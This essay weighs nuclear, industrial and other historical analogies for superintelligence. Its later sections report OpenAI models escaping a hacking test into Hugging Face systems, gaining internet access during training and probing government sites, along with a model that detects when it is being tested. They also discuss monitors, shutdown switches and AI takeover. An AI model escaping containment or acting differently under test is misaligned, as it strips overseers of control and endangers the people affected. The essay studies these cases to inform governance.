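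Like uranium for bombs, AI chips are scarce now. But physics sets a fixed minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve, and each chip does more. If computing costs fall as fast as Genewein and colleagues predict, controls that stop a small state from building a dangerous system today would have to cover ordinary computers in ten years. Chip controls therefore look like a way to delay the spread of dangerous AI, as uranium controls delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the delay would probably be shorter.

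A rival may also take them as hostile. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, another of the works Hatz reviewed, is meant to reduce that risk. Countries that regulate their most advanced AI would share its benefits, and only those that stayed out would lose access to chips. Critics of the nuclear treaties have long complained that in arrangements like this, the countries already ahead write the rules.

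### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation, into what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals face either a dominant enemy or an AI that nobody controls. They therefore threaten to sabotage the project, covertly at first, then by open cyberattack, and finally by bombing data centers. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation.

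A rival has reason to carry out the threat when

s × p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the project leads to disaster for the rival, L is the size of that loss, s is the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C is the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Take some invented numbers, with L set at 100. If p is 20 percent, a cyberattack works 80 percent of the time and its cost is 5, the left side is 16 and the threat is credible. Now suppose the developer hardens its defenses until cyberattacks work only 10 percent of the time. The left side falls to 2, and the threat is empty. Missiles might restore the 80 percent but raise the cost to 30, and then the rival would strike only once it put the chance of disaster above 37.5 percent.

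*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation that would be dangerously unstable.

MAIM requires rivals who can detect a project early, disable it, and tolerate the response. Large data centers are visible and vulnerable, so AI projects partly meet these conditions today, but a software breakthrough might leave rivals with nothing to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states announce in advance what would provoke them, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

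The nuclear precedent for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is weaker than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deters states from using a weapon they already have, while MAIM is supposed to deter them from building one. Threats of that kind have a poor record among great powers. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a cyberattack is cheaper than an air raid and kills nobody, but this reply holds only if cyberattacks work.

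Nuclear theory can also support the opposite policy. Seth Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, suggest threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist.

### How close does the analogy have to be?

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed repeatedly cite the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: software is hard to detect, private firms lead the research, and people disagree about the danger. How much these differences matter depends on the problem. Writers on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic, since a regulator can demand proof of safety from a private firm. Writers on international bodies mostly doubt that anyone could copy the IAEA. Those who study the 1940s mainly draw warnings from the period, and those who write about security strategy adapt nuclear concepts.

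AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy conceptually flawed, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, as deterrence theory did for MAIM. It can show which mistakes to avoid, such as a plan that locks in one country's lead. It can also make bold proposals respectable, because a government once seriously proposed the Baruch Plan.

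That is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but a much weaker one for using it to make predictions. The Baruch Plan is evidence that governments will consider radical controls after a shock but may not agree to them.

Gibbons accepts one part of the analogy, arguing that it usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

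But a nuclear launch kills directly, whereas a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the analogy, which Gibbons quotes, nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. This counts against any plan that treats a release like a launch. A second signature might stop a reckless release, but once the weights are public nobody can recall them. A superintelligence that acted on its own could be dangerous even before release, while the company was still testing it.

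Gibbons also thinks the Manhattan Project framing needs more scrutiny, and wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The project's history supports caution about racing. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for starting it, but the Germans turned out to be far behind, and the Allies did surprisingly little spying to check their progress. After the war, American officials made the opposite mistake and thought the Soviets would need many more years to build a bomb than they did. A government deciding whether to race to superintelligence could also overestimate or underestimate how close a rival is.

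Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. This challenges critics of the nuclear analogy, who often say that nuclear technology has a clear line of this kind and AI has none. States drew the line through years of political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the safest. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had hoped for a technical line, a way of treating reactor fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb, but this didn't work.

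So the lack of an obvious line is no reason to give up on rules for AI. But nuclear negotiators could argue about measurable things, such as how enriched a country's uranium was, while AI negotiators have no equally good measure of how dangerous a model is.

### The proposals of November 2026

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). After Hiroshima, the UN set up its atomic commission within six months, but the IAEA took twelve years. A year is enough time to start talks and perhaps to agree on principles, but it would be remarkably fast for setting up an inspectorate.

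Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had also signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

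It makes sense for companies to sign because they build AI, though the nuclear talks of 1946 offer no model for this. The absence of the two leading AI powers does have a precedent, since nuclear controls meant little until both superpowers wanted them. The Paris Call avoids the Baruch Plan's difficulty by asking for very little, so it may survive without doing much to restrain a race. Shared alerts could still be worth having, because they would give governments some of the information about one another's accidents that they lacked in the 1940s.

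*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Domestic rules would at least not have to wait for the United States and China to agree. But in 1946 the fight over domestic control made international control more partisan, and an American fight over AI rules could make Guterres's framework more partisan too if both come up in the same year.

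## Do steam, electricity and computing tell us how fast superintelligence would change the world?

Steam engines and electric motors took decades to raise productivity noticeably, and in the 1980s computers seemed to follow the same pattern. Some researchers expect AI to change the economy just as slowly, even if the technology improves quickly. Others think the earlier delays came from a shortage of human labor and know-how, which AI itself might supply. To judge between these views, we need to know what caused the delays.

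### Why electric factories took forty years

The economist Robert Solow joked that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, or electric generators. Thomas Edison had opened his first central power stations in 1882. By 1899, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares reached 50 percent roughly two decades later.

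Factory owners who did switch to electricity gained little at first. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts. This barely raised productivity, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work. The gains came when factories gave each machine its own small motor. Without the heavy shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building, with the machines arranged in the order materials moved through them.

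Many owners waited to electrify because their factories still worked, and tearing them down to save on power didn't pay. Expanding industries electrified sooner because they were putting up new buildings anyway.

The effect finally showed in the 1920s, when total factor productivity in American manufacturing (the output that growth in labor and capital can't explain) grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. His estimate is based on a statistical association, so it may include the effects of other improvements that owners made when they rebuilt their factories.

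### Steam was slow for a different reason

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam engines and railways together added to British productivity growth, and compared the result with estimates for computing and telecommunications in the United States.

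| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the classic years of the Industrial Revolution. Computing contributed more in its supposedly disappointing early years than steam did at its peak. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much of computers so soon. The comparison slightly favors computing, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. The estimates also omit indirect benefits, such as steam making it easier for industries to cluster in cities, but Crafts thinks most of those also came after 1850.

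Early steam engines were too expensive to run. Watt's design burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine did with 5. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in 1800, still £20 in 1830, and £8 by 1870.

So steam's impact was delayed mainly because the engines weren't good enough, whereas electricity's was delayed mainly because factories weren't suited to it. AI could avoid one kind of delay and still face the other.

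### The case that AI will be slow too

The best-known argument from these precedents is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish invention (better AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (people and companies deciding to use the products). Each has its own speed limit, and an economy changes only after adoption. They expect this to take decades in the median case. They also reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described.

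A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with more emphasis on how powerful AI is becoming. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly it affects the world.

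Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues use. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. If a new drug needed three years of research and seven years of trials, making the research instantaneous would make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast. But they want researchers to ask how far computer simulation and better regulation could shorten the trials.

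The speed of AI adoption is a problem for a simple version of this argument. Electricity took about 40 years to get from Edison's first power stations to half of American homes. The internet reached half of American adults in 2000, about seven years after the first popular graphical web browser. AI chatbots reached the same share a little over three years after ChatGPT's release.

This comparison makes AI look faster than it is, because an electric company had to wire each house, while people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own. Trying a chatbot is also a much smaller step than redesigning a job around one. Fewer than a third of the workers in Gallup's 2026 panel used AI frequently. Many offices may be at the same stage as factories that had bought an electric motor but still used it to turn the drive shafts installed for steam.

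### The case that AI could remove the delay

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked in *Explosive growth from AI automation* whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30 percent a year. They argue mainly that an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. If AI could do any job a person can, the economy could build workers too.

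The kind of equation that Crafts uses for British growth shows why this matters. A 1 percent increase in capital (machines and buildings) raises output by 0.4 percent, and a 1 percent increase in labor raises it by 0.6 percent. Between 1831 and 1873 the British labor force grew by about 1.25 percent a year and total factor productivity by 0.75 percent. Now suppose AI can do a share *a* of all work. In the long run, capital and AI labor can only grow as fast as the output that people reinvest in them, so they grow at the same rate as output, *g*:

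g = 0.4g + 0.6[a × g + (1 − a) × 1.25] + 0.75

Solving for *g* gives these long-run growth rates:

| Share of work AI can do | Yearly growth in output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Half | 3.75% |
| 90 percent | 13.75% |
| All | No stable rate; growth keeps rising |

The first row is close to Britain's actual growth of 2.4 percent. Automating half of all work barely changes the long-run growth rate, because the slow-growing human half still limits the economy. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. People who expect explosive growth and people who expect AI to be a normal technology could therefore agree about what AI does today and disagree only about whether any work will remain that humans must do.

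The equation leaves out some things that would speed growth up and others that would slow it down. It holds productivity growth at 0.75 percent, but AI researchers would also produce new ideas, which everybody can reuse. Erdil and Besiroglu count this as a reason for growth to accelerate. The equation also assumes that plenty of AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. In the drug example it can't, because no amount of extra research replaces a trial. Land, energy and minerals are also hard to increase, so they would slow growth even if AI did every job.

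Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) deals more directly with the delay that David described. It describes how AI could first direct human workers and later run robots that build more robots. Such an AI could have told a factory owner in 1890 how to lay out an electric factory, saving years of trial and error. But the old building would still have had value, so the owner would have waited for it to wear out unless the gain was large enough to justify scrapping it or a new competitor forced the owner to replace it sooner.

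### AI research as an early test

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than anyone else because they build the technology, understand it and don't need permission to use it in their own research. If AI can do the work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies, it should do so first at these companies.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

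*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what such a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better AI comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so Cotra estimates that the doubling requires labor to speed up by four to nine times. Because new methods also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the current speed-up in labor is about tenfold.

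These numbers give some support to both camps. If they are right, AI is already supplying its own research labor on a large scale, which no steam engine ever did. But they also mean that a roughly tenfold increase in labor only doubled progress, because the supply of computing power didn't grow tenfold as well. Limited computing power held back the gains from abundant labor even in the most favorable setting.

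Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, because better AI would speed up the work on still better AI. This depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. The history of steam or electricity has no equivalent that could settle the question.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper and more capable

Steam engines spread slowly because they were expensive and inefficient, but a similar delay looks unlikely to last long for AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In one case, the price of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less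 than 18 months later.

Roodman and Bye say how many times faster this is than the price falls of four earlier technologies. The last column converts their ratios into yearly price falls, which assumes that the ratios compare steady rates of decline.

| Technology | AI's price is falling faster by a factor of | Implied price fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% |
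| Computing power | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | 5% |

By Crafts's figures, steam power in a textile mill got only about 2 percent cheaper a year between 1830 and 1910.

Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The price of a test answer excludes the cost of checking the answer, fitting it into a company's work and taking responsibility for mistakes. These costs largely depend on people, so they probably fall much more slowly. The decline in the price of a particular level of performance also slows, from 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches that level to 32 percent a quarter two years later.

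METR measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers are easy to check. If that pace continued, models would handle tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours after about six more doublings, or 22 months. At the older pace, it would take about three and a half years.

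The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the doubling time while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. It always changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

However, the same proportional increase in task length may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Rapid progress on shorter tasks is therefore weak evidence of how fast later progress will be.

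A bigger concern is that the tests may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anybody, which would exaggerate the gap, but probably not by enough to explain all of it.

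In METR's own newer tests, models designed evaluations of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues likewise report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote for them. In the growth equation, the judgment these tasks require belongs to the share of work that still depends on people. That may change soon, since models have repeatedly learned to do things they failed at a year earlier.

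### How often technologies jump

Steady growth, however fast, gives people some warning. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps that came without warning in the history of nearly 40 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If the record length for a bridge had been growing by 5 meters a year, a new bridge 500 meters longer than the record would be a jump of about 100 years. AI Impacts found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than 100 years in at least one trend, and 53 whose jumps were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and the discovery in 1987 of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually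 high temperatures.

Whether a technology makes a sudden jump can depend entirely on which quantity we track. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps when measured by energy per kilogram. Over many centuries, chemists had made explosives only a few times more powerful for their weight. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the bombs were also extremely expensive, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

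About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because many of the trends were chosen after somebody suggested they might contain one. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not rare enough to rule one out for AI.

The method is also less informative about a technology that is already improving fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that suddenly handled tasks 100 times longer than expected would be only two years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of progress, which at this rate would be a ten-billion-fold increase. AI could therefore surprise everybody without producing a discontinuity by the survey's definition.

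### Which effects have to wait for adoption

History is most useful for predicting how fast institutions will adopt AI. Hospitals, courts and factories will have to change their rules, buildings and staff to get much out of AI, as factories did with electricity. They will change at a human pace for as long as humans make the decisions. The delay could be much shorter than the 40 years electricity took, since AI is cheap, needs little new wiring and can help with the redesign. But there is no precedent for most of the economy reorganizing within a year or two of a breakthrough.

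History gives much weaker evidence of limits on how fast AI itself can improve. Steam engines improved slowly because engineers had to learn how to build better boilers, and that is no guide to how quickly AI systems can find better ways to train AI systems. The most relevant evidence is AI's own record, but it is short and may stop being a good guide once AI does most of the research. Comparing AI with different past technologies would not fix this.

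Some effects of a technology don't depend on wide adoption. Nuclear fission changed relations between the great powers in 1945, when the United States had only a handful of bombs and nobody had built a nuclear power plant. A superintelligence could likewise change the world long before most hospitals and factories had adopted it, if a company kept it for its own use, or if it had its own aims and the company lost control of it.

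## Which features of superintelligence have no precedent, and what follows?

A superintelligence might be able to escape from its developers and copy itself many times, which no reactor or bomb can do. A new feature like this undermines a lesson from history only if the lesson depended on that feature being absent. We therefore need to check the features one at a time, rather than conclude, as some people do, that history has little to teach us about superintelligence.

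### Which lessons the differences break

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) list ten reasons why superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an essay accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some of the reasons are about how people treat the two technologies. For example, investors don't pay companies to make the world's nuclear stockpile ten times larger every year, and world leaders already work hard to prevent nuclear war. People can change how they treat AI, as AI leaders' recent calls for a slowdown suggest. The other reasons are about the technology itself and would remain even if everybody took the danger seriously.

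Unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligence could have its own aims, make plans and respond to whatever its overseers did. This weakens an important lesson from reactor safety, which is to put several barriers between a hazard and the public. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recommends this method for AI and cites nuclear power and aerospace as models.

If four barriers each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Even in a reactor, the failures may not be independent. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators. Independence is a much less safe assumption for a system with aims, because such a system could search for a single weakness that defeats several barriers, and try again when an attempt failed.

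Banks, prisons and intelligence agencies have experience with opponents who look for weaknesses. They know to watch insiders and to limit how much access a single stolen key gives. These habits are useful for AI too, but they developed against opponents about as intelligent as the defenders. Nobody knows how well they would work against a much more intelligent one.

An AI system that improved itself would undermine licensing, because a regulator's approval would apply to a version that no longer existed. Nuclear regulators don't have this problem, since reactors don't redesign themselves. Aircraft regulators require fresh approval for modified designs, and governments could do the same for AI as long as humans decided when a new version could run. The method would fail if new versions appeared faster than anyone could examine them.

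Copying weakens any policy that relies on controlling a scarce material, as the comparison between chips and uranium showed. But copying has precedents. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a computer worm that spread to thousands of machines, much faster than he had intended. Copies of one AI model also share its flaws, as aircraft of one type do. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded every plane of that type. An AI company could likewise shut down or repair every copy it controlled, but not copies that had escaped or been stolen.

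Safety tests assume that the thing being tested behaves the same way afterwards. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a new model often considered whether it was being tested. A car can't do that, but its makers can program it to detect a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Testing under realistic conditions would also help with AI, until a model could tell even a very realistic test from real use.

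### The argument that there is only one chance

The most serious difference is that the first major failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. People have made most dangerous technologies safer by studying accidents. In 1954, two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air within three months. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin until the metal cracked, and designers used the findings to build safer planes. After Chernobyl, engineers modified other Soviet reactors of the same type.

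Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this kind of learning won't work for superintelligence. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. People learn to control a dangerous technology largely by letting it fail and studying what went wrong.
2. If a superintelligence escaped human control, it could kill everyone, so nobody could use the lesson.
3. Nobody understands AI well enough to get it right without such lessons.
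4. So people probably won't get superintelligence right on the first attempt, and they won't get another.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that historical analogies apply "only in narrow ways", though they grant that AI has some advantages over reactors. Nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, whereas people who fully understood AI could choose how it thinks. But nobody is close to understanding it that well. AI could also help make its successors safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from this, because people have no good way to check whether the solutions it proposes would work.

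The phrase "one chance" is slightly misleading. Developers would probably build many systems powerful enough to cause a final disaster, and every one of them would have to stay under control. If they built 20 and each had a 1 percent chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of avoiding one would be

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent.

An 18 percent chance of catastrophe is enormous, even though each separate risk looks small. If developers learned enough from each system to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would fall to about 2 percent. So the argument depends heavily on how much people can learn from systems that don't cause a disaster.

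People have sometimes succeeded at the first attempt. NASA couldn't test the complete landing of its Curiosity rover on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker, so it tested the parts separately and simulated the rest. The rover landed safely in 2012, but roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed. The engineers also understood the physics very well, and a failed landing would have destroyed only a spacecraft.

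### What OpenAI learned from its pauses

The main reply to the one-chance argument is that developers can learn from weaker systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap that people could only practice for, so it initially held back GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by today's standards. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly advises governments to adopt widely accepted safeguards now and strengthen them as AI improves.

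This approach faced a test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

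OpenAI also expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from monitoring software was a false alarm.

On September 20 a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

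OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. When it resumed, it barred internet access during their training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November it published its full procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI regularly has its strongest models try to break through the barriers around its research systems, so that staff can repair weaknesses. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

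The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, whereas the company's 2.5-hour response included the time people needed to work out what was happening and decide what to do. A faster switch doesn't shorten that earlier stage, so the company's response didn't shrink from 2.5 hours to 35 seconds.

People who favor gradual learning can argue that the process worked. After the July failure, OpenAI improved its monitoring, which caught the September failure quickly, and nobody has reported serious harm from it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company was also willing to hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in late September because, in the words of its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

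Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that OpenAI's isolation failed twice in three months, the second time after the company strengthened that isolation. OpenAI's repairs closed gaps that models had already found. Staff could take 2.5 hours because the model wasn't capable enough to do much in that time. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that the company expects to have to pause training again.

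OpenAI's own statements support part of this reply. OpenAI says lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". According to 日本時事新聞, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm on its own. It also wants developers to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, before they continue training a frontier model. But OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that such a case is hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

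The pause is good evidence that a company can learn from failures while it can still catch and stop its models. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no model has yet been powerful enough to cause a failure that can't be undone. Developers could get better evidence by writing down how they expect each new model to fail before they train it. If their predictions kept coming true, lessons would be carrying over from one model to the next. Frequent failures they hadn't predicted would be a reason to stop well before superintelligence.

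### Precedents from outside technology

Some writers look for precedents in other parts of history. In 2026 James Miller published a catalog, written with extensive help from AI, that pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with harms that have already happened. One pair concerns systems that pursue a measurable stand-in for what their designers want. Chinese milk buyers once measured protein by nitrogen content, so suppliers added melamine, a toxic chemical rich in nitrogen. Another concerns takeovers by a stronger party, such as Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire with a few hundred men. Miller aims to show that fears about superintelligence extend patterns we already know and are not mere fantasy.

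Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies for it. He didn't object to using them to explain an idea, but he complained that people treat them as evidence and choose the ones that suit their conclusion. Someone who wants AI to seem dangerous may compare it to a baby chimpanzee, which can turn on the people who raised it. But people also raise golden retrievers, and that comparison suggests the opposite. Barnett thought such comparisons could show that an outcome was possible, but not that it was likely.

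Barnett wanted people to argue directly from what AI systems are like. He expected AI to enter society gradually, with people inspecting it and shaping its behavior, and he called this a simple extension of existing trends. But extending a trend also assumes the future will resemble the past, so it needs the same kind of defense as an analogy.

His complaint about selective examples applies to Miller's catalog. One of its pairs compares AI with hired soldiers who turned on their employers, including Rome's Praetorian Guard, which murdered emperors and once auctioned the throne, and the Wagner Group, a private army that marched on Moscow in 2023. We can't use the list to estimate how often hired soldiers rebel, because Miller picked soldiers who did. The Swiss Guard, by contrast, has protected popes since 1506, and most of its men in Rome died defending Clement VII in 1527.

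The comparison becomes more useful when we split it into separate questions, because history can answer some of them better than others.

| Question | Closest precedent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Will people hand vital systems to a powerful agent before they can be sure of its loyalty? | Rulers who let hired soldiers control forts and treasuries | Well, because people still make this choice |
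| Will careful training keep the agent loyal? | The Janissaries, whom Ottoman sultans took from their families as boys and raised as soldiers | Poorly, because they came to defend their own wealth and privileges, which an AI might not care about |
| Could people remove a disloyal agent? | Sultan Mahmud II, who destroyed the Janissaries in 1826 | Hardly at all, because he had other soldiers who could defeat them |

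Some modern evidence already bears on the first question. OpenAI lets employees use unreleased models that can access its source code and internal messages. It tests the models beforehand, but still describes this internal deployment as a large change in risk.

History has no example of all three problems together in an agent far more intelligent than its employers, and good evidence on one question doesn't make up for that. Take some invented numbers. Suppose history convinces us that there is a 90 percent chance people will hand over control. The chance that the agent then turns out disloyal might be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, and the chance that people can't remove it anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. The combined risk is

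lowest: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5 percent

highest: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 40 percent.

The mercenary precedent answers one question almost completely, but the final estimate could still be 90 times higher or lower. Research on whether training makes AI systems reliably loyal, and on whether people can shut down a system that resists, could narrow that range a lot, while more examples of mercenaries wouldn't narrow it much.

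### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have sometimes had to judge a possible catastrophe without any precedent. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, release more energy and set the whole atmosphere on fire. There were no past cases to study and no safe way to run the experiment. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, soon calculated that such a fire was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report dated 1946.

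A fire keeps burning only if it produces heat at least as fast as it loses heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained.

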